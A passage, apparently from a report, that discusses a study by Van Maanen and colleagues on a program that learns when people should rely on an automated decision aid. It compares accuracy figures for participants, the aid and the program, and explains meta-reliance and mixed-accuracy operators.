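| Participants' first answers | about 52.5% |
| Siding with the aid in a random 52% of disagreements | about 62% (calculated) |
| What participants did | 66% |
| The program | 70% |
| Always following the aid | about 70% (by design) |
| Always knowing who is right | about 86% (calculated) |

The program matched the aid because it soon came to follow the aid almost always. The aid was so much more accurate than the average participant that after 50 trials it would have the better record in about 97% of cases, and the program would follow it from then on. Participants on average also ranked the aid above themselves, but unlike the program, they did not always act on that ranking.

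Unlike the program, the participants seem to have had some sense of which of their own answers to keep. If they had sided with the aid in a random 52% of disagreements, they would have got about 62% of answers right, but they got 66%. This comparison is rough, because the accuracy of their first answers is an estimate and they occasionally chose a third number. Still, a program that used this sense might have beaten the aid.

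Van Maanen and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both by adding a second layer, which they call *meta-reliance*. When the person and the program differed on whom to rely on, this layer chose between them according to how often each had been right about that before. To the researchers' surprise, it got 69% correct, not significantly different from the simpler program. But like the simpler program, the second layer used overall tallies, and because the program's choices were right more often than the participants', it would usually have picked the program's. To do better, it would have had to identify the situations in which people choose well, for instance by using participants' ratings of how sure they were of each answer.

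The researchers ran the program on recorded answers, so no participant saw its recommendations. A person who rejects the aid's answer might also reject the program's recommendation to accept it. Letting the program make the final decision would avoid this problem, but the person could no longer correct the program.

A program of this kind can help more when some operators are more accurate than the aid and others are less accurate. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time, half of the operators are right 60% of the time, and the other half are right 80% of the time. Always following the aid gives 70% correct answers. Once the program has learned which operators are more accurate than the aid, it follows them and uses the aid's answers for the rest, which gives 75%.
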